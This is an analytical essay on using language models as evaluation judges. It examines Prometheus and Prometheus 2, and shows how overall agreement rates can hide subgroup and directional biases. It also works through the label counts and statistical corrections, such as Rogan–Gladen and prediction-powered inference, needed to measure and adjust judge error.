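This produced 100,000 scored answers. In step 3, GPT-4 received the score first and wrote the answer and the feedback to fit it. Prometheus learned to do the reverse, reading the answer, writing feedback and then giving a score.

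The researchers tried to keep two biases out of the data. They told GPT-4 to give every answer the same number of sentences as the reference, so most answers were about 200 tokens (word pieces) long regardless of score. They also included 20,000 answers at each score, so that the model wouldn't learn to favour whichever score was most common.

These steps keep the data from linking longer answers to higher scores, but they may not remove any preference for length that Llama-2-Chat already had. Kim and colleagues found no sign that Prometheus gave longer answers higher scores on two test sets, though they note that neither set contained answers designed to expose such a bias. The answers couldn't be balanced by source because GPT-4 had written all of them. If GPT-4 favored answers in its own style, nothing in the data would have corrected that bias.

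### What the rubric, the reference answer and the feedback add

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B model several times, leaving out one part each time, and measured how closely its scores followed GPT-4's. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. The first test uses new rubrics but comes from the same process as the training data. The second, Vicuna Bench, has 80 general chat questions.

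| Version of Prometheus 7B | New rubrics, same process | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Every part helps, and the reference answer helps most. But the table uses GPT-4 as the standard, so it shows what helps a model imitate it.

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the successor model, provides better evidence. On a set of answers that people had scored, adding a reference answer raised the larger Prometheus 2 model's correlation with those scores from 0.411 to 0.555, and GPT-4's from 0.616 to 0.679. Mixtral-8x7B, the open model underlying the larger Prometheus 2, improved only from 0.377 to 0.386. So a reference answer brings judges closer to people, and training seems to teach a judge to use it.

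Users of the released judge can easily miss this benefit because the default prompts in the project's software package leave out the reference answer, according to prometheus-eval's *API Reference*.

### Prometheus 2 and pairwise verdicts

The original Prometheus can compare two answers only by scoring each separately, and it often gives both the same score. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues built a set of pairs from the existing data. Each of the 20,000 instructions had five answers with scores from 1 to 5, which make ten pairs, or 200,000 pairs in total. The answer with the higher score counted as better. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two answers in each pair. The researchers put the better answer first in exactly half of the pairs so that Prometheus 2 wouldn't learn to favour a position.

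The researchers then trained two copies of the same base model, one to score single answers and one to compare pairs, and merged them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the simplest kind of merging takes a weighted average of each number:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pair}}$$

For the final models, they used a variant called DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes that training made to the base model and scales up the rest before combining the two copies.

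The merged 8x7B model averaged 79.2% accuracy on three sets of human verdicts, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on both tasks at once and 75.4% for one trained only on pairs. In a test with the smaller base model, merging two copies trained on the same task didn't help, so the gain probably comes from combining the tasks. The researchers say they cannot fully explain why merging works.

The merged model can compare two answers directly or score each one separately, but the two methods don't always agree. On MT-Bench pairs, the 8x7B model chose the answer people preferred 72.0% of the time when comparing and 61.7% of the time when scoring. Some of that gap comes from equal scores, which the researchers counted as errors.

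The released judge doesn't correct for position bias by itself. The prompt published with prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0*, the smaller Prometheus 2 model, allows only "A" or "B" as a verdict. The package's comparison function takes the two answers in one order, and its documentation doesn't describe swapping them.

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) added their own swap of the answer order when using a 14B judge from *M-Prometheus* (2025), a multilingual family of judges trained with a similar method. When the two orders gave different verdicts, the judge scored each answer under the same rubric, and the answer with the higher score won. Equal scores counted as a tie.

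This fallback settles some pairs that Zheng and colleagues would record as ties, and position can't affect a score given to a single answer. But if M-Prometheus is like Prometheus 2, scoring is its less accurate method, and the fallback relies on scoring for the pairs that are hardest for it to judge.

### How closely Prometheus matches people

The best-known result for Prometheus is its correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882 and far above GPT-3.5's 0.392. It rests on 45 items, each with its own rubric, and Kim and colleagues left out coding and mathematics questions. If the items are independent, a standard approximation gives this 95% confidence interval:

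$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.897) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{45-3}}\right) \approx 0.82 \text{ to } 0.94$$

The same calculation gives about 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.11 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5. Prometheus was clearly better than GPT-3.5 on these items, but the data can't show whether it was better or worse than GPT-4.

The 45 items were probably also easier than usual. If Prometheus and GPT-4 both follow the same human scores this closely, they must also follow each other. The lowest correlation they could have is

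$$0.897 \times 0.882 - \sqrt{(1-0.897^2)(1-0.882^2)} \approx 0.58$$

Yet on the full MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench sets, the correlation between Prometheus and GPT-4 was only about 0.47. Some of the 45 items came from those sets, without their coding and mathematics questions, and the rest came from a test that GPT-4 had written in the same way as the training data.

The result is more modest on a larger test, MT-Bench's human verdicts. With ties included, the 13B Prometheus matched these verdicts 57.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4, 52.3% for the untrained Llama-2-Chat, and 34.3% for random guessing. After a correction for chance, agreement is about 0.36 for Prometheus and about 0.45 for GPT-4. Two people agree with each other at roughly the same corrected rate as GPT-4 on MT-Bench's first questions.

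Supporters of written criteria can fairly object that the researchers gave Prometheus no reference answer and used simply human preference as the criterion, which removed much of what is supposed to make the judge trustworthy. The test still shows that training on rubrics doesn't by itself produce a judge that predicts general preferences as well as GPT-4 did.

For Prometheus 2, the results depend heavily on who supplied the labels:

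| Judge | MT-Bench human verdicts, no ties | MT-Bench human verdicts, with ties | Prometheus 2's in-domain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, before training | 71.4% | 51.9% | 84.0% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 72.0% | 55.1% | 90.7% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 70.8% | 50.5% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 79.9% | 60.4% | 85.5% |

The in-domain test consists of 2,000 pairs made in the same way as the training pairs. GPT-4 wrote both answers in each pair, and no person chose between them. The answer GPT-4 wrote to deserve a higher score counts as correct. Both Prometheus 2 models beat GPT-4 on this test but do worse than it at matching human verdicts, so the 90.7% mostly shows how well the model learned the pattern in its training data.

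The difference between 72.0% and 90.7% isn't all due to overfitting, though. Even people agree with each other on only 81% of MT-Bench votes without ties. The in-domain pairs are also easier, because six of the ten pairs made from each instruction have target scores at least two points apart.

The comparison with Mixtral is more worrying because training it on 300,000 examples with rubrics and feedback raised its accuracy on MT-Bench's human verdicts by only half a percentage point when ties were excluded. Accuracy rose more on other tests, including from 73.5% to 80.0% on another set of human verdicts. Rubric training can therefore bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's, but not reliably.

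### Reading the feedback

Kim and colleagues also asked people which judge wrote better feedback on the same 45 items. People preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. Three people compared these two judges, making at most 135 comparisons, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. People rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical.

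Specific feedback can still be wrong. In one problem, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right, which means he is facing south. The answer being graded was east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct direction and Prometheus's gave west, but the annotators rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

In another example, a program that should count how often one word appears in a file mistakenly counts every word. GPT-4 found the mistake and gave the program 3 out of 5, while Prometheus praised it as correct and gave it 5. A programmer could catch Prometheus's error by checking the feedback against the code, but would then be doing the judge's work. Today's models are much better at both kinds of problem, so these errors should be rarer. Inspection still depends on a reader who can tell a true reason from a plausible one and who takes the time to check.

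### Whether verdicts follow from the judge's own scores

Written criteria can make a verdict trustworthy only if the verdict depends on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Four judges compared models' answers with a baseline model's. They rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion mattered for the question, then gave an overall verdict on a five-level scale.

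The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the judge's rating on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict the ratings don't explain. They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the ratings, and used whichever of the two fitted better. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts remained unexplained.

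| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures are easier to interpret as square roots. Knowing all five ratings cuts the typical error in guessing GPT-4o-mini's verdict by about half. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, it cuts the error by only 5% to 7%, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the ratings about which answer the model chose.

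The unexplained part may come from sources other than bias, including random variation and the instruction to weigh the criteria differently for different questions, which a single set of weights can't capture. When the software couldn't find a verdict in the judge's output, it recorded "no preference", which could also weaken the link. Still, GPT-4o-mini did much better under the same instructions, so the method alone can't explain the worst results. The study covers one benchmark and four general-purpose models, none from the Prometheus family.

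Feuer and colleagues also found that ratings on different criteria were highly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs. Some correlation is expected because strong answers are often good in several ways, but completeness and conciseness should sometimes conflict. The judges may have formed one overall impression and based all five ratings on it. If so, even a verdict that matched the ratings perfectly would be weak evidence that the criteria had guided it.

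A developer can fix part of this problem by having the judge rate one criterion at a time, instead of asking for an overall verdict, and combining the ratings with weights chosen in advance. Prometheus suits this well because it applies one rubric per prompt. The ratings then determine the verdict. But if the judge rates long answers as more correct than they are, that bias will carry over into the verdict. Rating the criteria separately can also change the scores themselves. They changed a lot when Feuer and colleagues had judges do this, although the ranking of models stayed the same.

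### Later judges and results by subgroup

Rubrics can make bias against a subgroup less likely, but checking whether they have requires results for each subgroup. The Prometheus papers report some results by question category. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 human-labelled pairs, the 7B and 13B versions of the original Prometheus have almost the same overall accuracy, 80.1% and 79.2%. But the 13B model is more accurate on the helpfulness pairs (81.4% against 69.5%), and the 7B model is more accurate on the pairs labelled "other" (90.7% against 76.7%). Each category has so few pairs that chance could explain part of these differences. The figures also don't show whether the errors favoured one kind of answer.

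Huang and colleagues used M-Prometheus-14B to rank 20 models and report the results by category. With their best method overall, its ranking on mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.96 with Arena's ranking, compared with only 0.68 for writing. They used the same Arena ranking for every category, so the correlation for writing may be lower partly because the models that write best aren't the ones Arena's visitors like best overall.

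*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine rubrics with protection against bias. It first trains a model to follow rubrics, then trains it to prefer unbiased judgments over biased judgments of the same case. The biases come from irrelevant features, including the order, length and format of the answers and the model that wrote them. A final stage rewards the judge for reaching the same conclusion whether it scores answers separately or compares them.

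On a test with human labels, the 8B version of FairJudge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Its scores were consistent with its pairwise verdicts in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%. The main results don't break down the judge's errors by the length or source of the answers, although the training targeted bias from both. Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the stage meant to reduce bias, and it agreed with people 75.7% of the time. That difference of about one percentage point can't show whether long answers, or answers from a particular model, still win more often than they should.

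## The view that bias must be measured group by group

An agreement rate is an average over all the labelled pairs, and every error lowers it by the same amount, so it can't show which pairs the judge gets wrong or which answers gain from the mistakes. People who want bias measured group by group can accept that the rate is useful for comparing judges in general, but they deny that a rate of 85%, or even 95%, rules out a serious bias in some subgroup. To rule that out, developers have to count the errors within the subgroup, separately in each direction.

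### Small subgroups barely move the total

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 87% of most pairs, but on only 60% of the pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other. If those pairs make up a tenth of the labelled set, overall agreement is

$$0.9 \times 0.87 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.843$$

A developer who sees 84.3% overall agreement has no reason to suspect that the judge does little better than chance on one pair in ten.

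In the worst case, a judge that disagrees with people on a share $d$ of all pairs can have an error rate as high as $d/g$ in a subgroup that makes up a share $g$ of them. A judge with 85% overall agreement could disagree with people on every pair in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the set, if it agreed with them on 94.4% of the rest. Overall agreement would have to reach 98.5% to guarantee at least 85% in every subgroup of that size. Few real judges are likely to be this lopsided, but overall agreement alone isn't enough to rule it out.

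### Agreement ignores the direction of errors

The noisy judge and the biased judge in the earlier example had the same agreement rate, and this can also happen when judges compare two systems. Suppose people prefer system X and system Y equally often, and a judge errs on 15% of the pairs. X wins 50% of the time if the errors balance and 65% if they all favour X, but the judge agrees with people on 85% of the pairs in both cases.

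Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general version of this. Let $f_X$ be the share of all pairs that the judge wrongly gives to X, and $f_Y$ the share that it wrongly gives to Y. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - (f_X + f_Y) \qquad\qquad \text{bias towards X} = f_X - f_Y$$

Agreement depends on the sum of the two error rates, but bias depends on their difference, so with an agreement rate of $r$, the bias can be as large as $1-r$ in either direction if there are enough pairs to get wrong. One system's score could be too high by that amount and another's too low, so the agreement rate guarantees the right order only for systems whose true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. The best models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above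 99%.

This is also a worst case, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rankings in Han and Kim's study show that a judge with low agreement can do far better. But a judge's errors can realistically penalize the best systems. Suppose an evaluator grades models by comparing their answers with a weaker judge's, and each model is right wherever the judge is right. A better model then differs from the judge on more questions, because it also gets right what the judge gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions, this reverses the ranking completely. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, to grade Claude Sonnet and invented versions of it with wrong answers corrected. The more accurate versions ranked lower. When Llama-3-70B (79% accurate) graded ten leading models, the order changed a lot but didn't fully reverse.

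In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), thirteen judges graded the answers of nine models in a fairly simple setting. Judges that agreed closely with people could still give very different scores, and even the best differed from human scores by up to 5 points. The judges tended to be lenient, so their errors didn't simply cancel out. Smaller judges still ranked the nine models reasonably well, which fits the argument that averaging can still give a correct ranking when a bias affects all systems about equally.

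Counting a judge's errors in each direction over the whole set won't reveal biases that cancel out. For example, a judge might favour long answers to writing questions and short answers to coding questions by the same amount. Overall, long and short answers would then win about as often as they should.

### Accurate judges that miss most of the bad items

The clearest measured case concerns feedback on faulty Python programs written by high-school students. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write the feedback and then judge whether each comment was valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models. Most of the model judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

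Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so this hardly affected overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right on

$$0.925 \times 0.96 + 0.075 \times 0.25 \approx 0.907$$

of the comments. That looks respectable, but a judge that accepted everything would reach 92.5%.

The judge's leaning also makes models look more alike than they are. If a share $g$ of a model's comments is valid, the judge accepts a share $0.75 + 0.21g$ of all its comments, so the gap between any two models shrinks to about a fifth of its true size. By the human labels, 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's were valid, a gap of nearly 9 points. The judge would accept 93.2% and 95.0%, a gap of less than 2 points.

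Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Most judges accepted most of the bad comments, so a majority vote caught only 19.2% of them. When Jain and colleagues rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected, they caught 30.9%. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are probably better at finding mistakes in student code.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a pairwise task. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. Researchers use such pairs to test language models, and need people to confirm that the intended sentence is the better one. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models could do this checking. They used 348 English pairs, each with about 20 human votes. In the table, the faulty pairs are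 the 19 on which no more than half of the voters chose the intended sentence.

| Who chose the better sentence | Agreement with the majority of other voters | Faulty pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |

Gemini had the highest agreement but found the fewest faulty pairs. This is possible because faulty pairs are too few to affect overall agreement much. Someone who always chose the intended sentence would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs and find no faulty ones. One of the pairs that the models missed was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", where half of the voters rejected the first sentence, the intended one.

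The percentages in the last column are rough because they are based on only 19 faulty pairs, and some of these pairs may reflect differences in dialect. The models did better on a larger set in Quebec French, finding 38% to 46% of the 112 faulty pairs, compared with 50% for one person.

Tang and Qu also checked the direction of the errors. They had Gemini rate each sentence separately and flag a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Among pairs that people supported, ten open models were 18.9 points less accurate on the flagged pairs than on the others. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. A benchmark author who trusted Gemini would therefore have removed many questions that people find sound and that are hard for models. Part of this effect comes from pairs that are hard for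 everyone, since the models were also 13.7 points less accurate on pairs flagged by a single person. The main result held in Dutch, with a gap of 13.4 points. The ranking of the ten models barely changed in any of these tests, so someone who looked only at the ranking would have missed the inflated scores.

### How many labels a subgroup needs

The obvious response is to calculate agreement separately for each subgroup, but most labelled sets are too small. If a set has 200 random pairs, a subgroup that makes up a tenth of them has about 20. With 85% agreement in that subgroup, the 95% margin of error is

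$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 percentage points either way. The true rate could easily be 70%.

A developer might want an 80% chance of noticing that agreement in a subgroup has fallen from the usual 85% to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of labels this takes is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 110$$

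All of the labels have to come from the subgroup. If the developer draws pairs at random and the subgroup makes up a tenth of them, the developer needs about 1,100 labels in total.

Detecting a bias can take even more pairs, because only the judge's errors show its direction. Twenty pairs at 85% agreement contain about three errors, and an unbiased judge would make all three in the same direction a quarter of the time. Even if every error goes in the same direction, a developer needs six errors, or about 40 pairs, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If three quarters of the errors go in one direction, the developer needs about 29 errors for the same 80% chance of detecting the bias. That takes about 190 pairs from the subgroup, which would require drawing about 1,900 pairs at random.

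Three papers from 2026 illustrate what data researchers collect. Their judges give single verdicts instead of comparing pairs, but the arithmetic is the same.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots break nine rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering the user. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2026) tests how well AI agents remember what happened during long tasks. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots give different advice to users whose names suggest different genders or social statuses.

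| Labelled set | Items | Subgroups of interest | Average items in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zhu and colleagues, first study | 90 | 9 rules | 10 |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | 198 | 9 subject areas | 22 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 300 | 6 kinds of task | 50 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people on 92.67% of the 300 items, but they don't break this down by task. The judge made 22 errors, an average of fewer than four per task. It wrongly rejected 15 answers and wrongly accepted 7. An unbiased judge would split its errors at least that unevenly about 13% of the time, so even the results for all 300 items don't establish that the judge is biased toward rejecting answers.

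In the first study in *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people 86.7% of the time. This pooled figure gave little information about individual rules, so the researchers collected 180 more items, 20 for each rule, with two human labels per item. On these items, the pooled rate was 82.2%, but agreement ranged from 97.5% for invented personal details to 70.0% for both flattery and deferring to the user.

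Some of that range is probably luck. If the judge were equally good on all nine rules, its best and worst results would still typically differ by about 18 points with 40 independent comparisons per rule. The expected gap is larger here because the two labels on each item tend to match. The result for flattery has some support, since the two human labels agreed 90.0% of the time and two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 65.0%. Even a study designed to measure each subgroup can leave this doubt when it has 20 items per subgroup.

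### Attributes missing from the labelled set

A labelled set gives no information about a subgroup it doesn't include. All 300 labelled answers in *AMA-Bench* came from GPT-5.2, but in the main comparison of memory systems, Qwen3-32B both wrote and judged the answers. The 92.67% figure therefore can't show whether Qwen3-32B scores its own answers too highly. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with GPT-5-mini writing the answers, and their own memory system still came first. This makes it less likely that self-preference decided the winner, but it doesn't measure the judge's errors on answers written by Qwen3-32B.

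The study of user names has a similar gap. Its two judges rated answers from GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models, but people rated only those from GPT-4o mini. Abeliuk and colleagues also acknowledge that the judges themselves might treat the user profiles differently. If they do, a difference in scores between two groups of users could come from the judge rather than the chatbot. To find out, they would need enough human ratings of answers to both groups within each subject area, and 22 items per area is far too few.

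The prompt can also omit an attribute. Labellers and judges on MT-Bench saw the answers without their authors' names, so even perfect agreement there could not show how a judge reacts to a famous name. Label-effect experiments test this by adding the name.

### Labellers who share the judge's bias

So far the human verdicts have counted as correct. If the labellers are biased, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often than an unbiased judge will.

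The noisy and biased judges described earlier each erred on 20 of 100 pairs. The noisy judge wrongly chose the longer answer ten times and the shorter answer ten times, while the biased judge wrongly chose the longer answer all 20 times. The longer answer was better in 50 of the 100 pairs, and the shorter answer was better in the rest.

Now suppose that the labellers were in a hurry and also made 20 errors, all towards the longer answer. Assume that, within each group of 50 pairs, each judge's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. The biased judge and the labellers will make the same error on about 8 pairs, so they disagree on 12 + 12 = 24 and agree on 76%. The noisy judge and the labellers will make the same error on about 4. They disagree on 6 + 16 = 22 of the pairs where the shorter answer is better and on 10 of the others, so they agree on only 68%.

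A developer who used these labels to choose a judge would pick the biased one by a clear margin. If the biased judge erred on the same pairs as the labellers, perhaps because both favoured the same padded answers, its agreement could reach 100%.

Splitting the labels into subgroups doesn't fix this, because the labels are wrong within the subgroup too. Developers need a better source of verdicts, such as experts with more time or questions with checkable answers. Dorner and colleagues argue that if crowdworkers' majority verdicts don't consistently match the ones an evaluator wants, the evaluator has to correct for the crowdworkers' bias just as for a model's.

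### The cost of testing many subgroups

Testing every subgroup isn't a good answer either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what language model judges need to see, examines 22 subsets of its data without correcting for the number of tests, and lists this as a limitation. With 22 independent tests at the usual 5% level, an unbiased judge would fail at least one about two-thirds of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 22, but detecting a fall from 85% to 75% then takes about 210 labels per subgroup instead of about 110.

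Each label counts towards every subgroup its pair belongs to, so fewer than 22 times 210 labels are needed if the subgroups overlap. But overlap makes the results harder to interpret. If one company's model usually writes the longer answer, a judge that favours length and a judge that favours the company will make much the same errors. Telling them apart requires pairs in which that company's answer is shorter, and there may be few of these. Regression can estimate the effect of the source while controlling for length, but it depends on the same pairs.

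The number of possible subgroups also grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 subgroups when taken one at a time and another 180 when taken two at a time, and no one will label enough pairs of answers for all of them.

Developers have to choose a few subgroups in advance, based on which biases are plausible and which would do the most harm, and then label extra pairs from those. Sampling the subgroup directly takes 110 labels, while random sampling takes 1,100. Researchers can also group items by how strongly people agree about them, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. Any bias nobody thought of will still go untested, which I think is the most serious weakness of the group-by-group view.

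### Correcting the total

Supporters of overall measurement can reply with a stronger argument than the agreement rate. If human labels show how often a judge errs in each direction, an evaluator can subtract the bias from the judge's results without knowing its cause.

Suppose a judge compares X and Y on 10,000 questions and X wins 57%. People judge another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same kind of questions:

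| | Judge picks X | Judge picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer X | 92 | 8 |
| People prefer Y | 22 | 78 |

The judge agrees with people on 85% of these pairs, but its errors lean towards X. When people prefer X, it picks X 92% of the time. This rate is its sensitivity, $q_1$. When people prefer Y, it picks Y 78% of the time, which is its specificity, $q_0$. If people prefer X on a share $\theta$ of all questions, the judge will give X a share

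$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term counts X's deserved wins and the second counts the wins it gets by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.57 + 0.78 - 1}{0.78 + 0.92 - 1} = \frac{0.35}{0.70} = 0.50$$

The formula comes from medicine, where it estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges.

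Prediction-powered inference is a simpler method. It takes the judge's result on the large set and adds the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled set:

$$\hat\theta = 0.57 + (0.50 - 0.57) = 0.50$$

The gap is negative because the judge gave X 114 of the 200 labelled pairs and people gave it 100. A refined version, often called PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight chosen to make the margin of error as small as possible. The standard formulas give these margins:

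| Method | X's share of wins | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 57% | ±1.0 points |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±4.9 points |

If people are evenly split, the most precise result in the table is wrong. Both corrections remove the bias without anyone having to know whether it came from length, source or something else, which is an advantage over testing subgroups one by one. But the Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly less precise than an estimate from the 200 human verdicts alone.

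Rogan–Gladen's main advantage is that evaluators may be able to reuse it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose a third system, W, beats Y on 70% of questions. With the error rates above, the judge would prefer W on 71%. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 70%, while subtracting the old 7-point gap gives 64%.

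Whether the error rates stay the same across groups has to be tested. The labels in *AMA-Bench* imply that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are each about 93%. Correcting the paper's main results with these rates would raise the best memory system's accuracy from 57.2% to 58.4% and lower the worst system's from 12.3% to 5.8%. These corrections assume that the judge has the same error rates on Qwen3-32B's answers as on GPT-5.2's, an assumption no one has tested.

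### How few labels the correction saves

In the example, 200 labels plus the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 400 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving can't exceed a certain limit. For any unbiased method that uses randomly chosen labels and yes-or-no verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the evaluated model's score is at least as high as the judge's agreement rate, assuming that rate is 50% or more. In that situation, a judge can't do better than halve the number of human labels, no matter how many verdicts it produces.

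The condition describes a new model that is better than its judge at the test. It rarely holds for pairwise comparison, where a model's score is its share of wins and would have to exceed about 85%. But the limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still applies. If people are evenly split and the errors are balanced, $\rho$ equals Cohen's kappa. A judge with 85% agreement then has a kappa of 0.7 and roughly doubles the effective number of labels. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 adds only a third, and a fivefold increase requires 95% agreement. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible factor was below two for all six models.

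High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose people prefer X to a weak opponent on 95% of questions, and the judge also prefers X on 95% but picks the other 5% at random. The judge agrees with people 90.5% of the time and has no net bias, but its verdicts contain no information about which questions X lost, so an evaluator would do just as well without them.

### A corrected average can leave every subgroup wrong

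The correction also applies only to the average. Return to the 200 labelled pairs, and suppose that X's answer is much longer than Y's in 20 of them. People split those pairs 10 to 10, while the judge gives 18 of them to X, with eight errors towards X and none towards Y. People also split the other 180 pairs evenly, and the judge gives X 96 of those. Agreement is 60% in the subgroup and 88% elsewhere, close to the figures in the first example. If the large set follows the same pattern, the two corrections give the following shares of wins for X:

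| | People | Judge | Rogan–Gladen, overall error rates | Prediction-powered inference, overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| X's answer much longer | 50% | 90% | 97% | 83% |
| Other pairs | 50% | 53% | 45% | 46% |

Both methods get the overall figure exactly right but are wrong for both the subgroup and the rest. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 7 points everywhere, although the judge's bias is 40 points in the subgroup and about 3 points elsewhere. Rogan–Gladen makes the subgroup estimate worse because it applies the judge's usual error rates, under which 90% would indicate very good answers.

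The corrected total may be enough for someone who only wants to know which system is better on this mix of questions. But it will be wrong if the mix changes. If half of next month's pairs have a much longer answer from X, the judge will give X about 72%, and subtracting 7 points will leave 65% when the right figure is still 50%. The corrected total also doesn't help a person whose case falls in the subgroup.

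The remedy is to estimate the correction separately in each subgroup, but each estimate then rests on fewer human labels. With 20 labels, prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate of 50% for the subgroup, but the margin of error is about 22 points either way, no better than using the 20 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies within each subgroup. In their experiments on leading models, combining the judge with labels from every subgroup rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven, and offers a version of its correction that allows error rates to differ between regions of the data.

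Measured results confirm that using one correction for different groups can do serious damage. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with known answers. Here the subgroup is the source of the answer. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
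|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 points | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was slightly better, but the judge's verdicts made it look much worse, and the shared correction more than doubled the apparent gap. The gap grew because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the real ones. This denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

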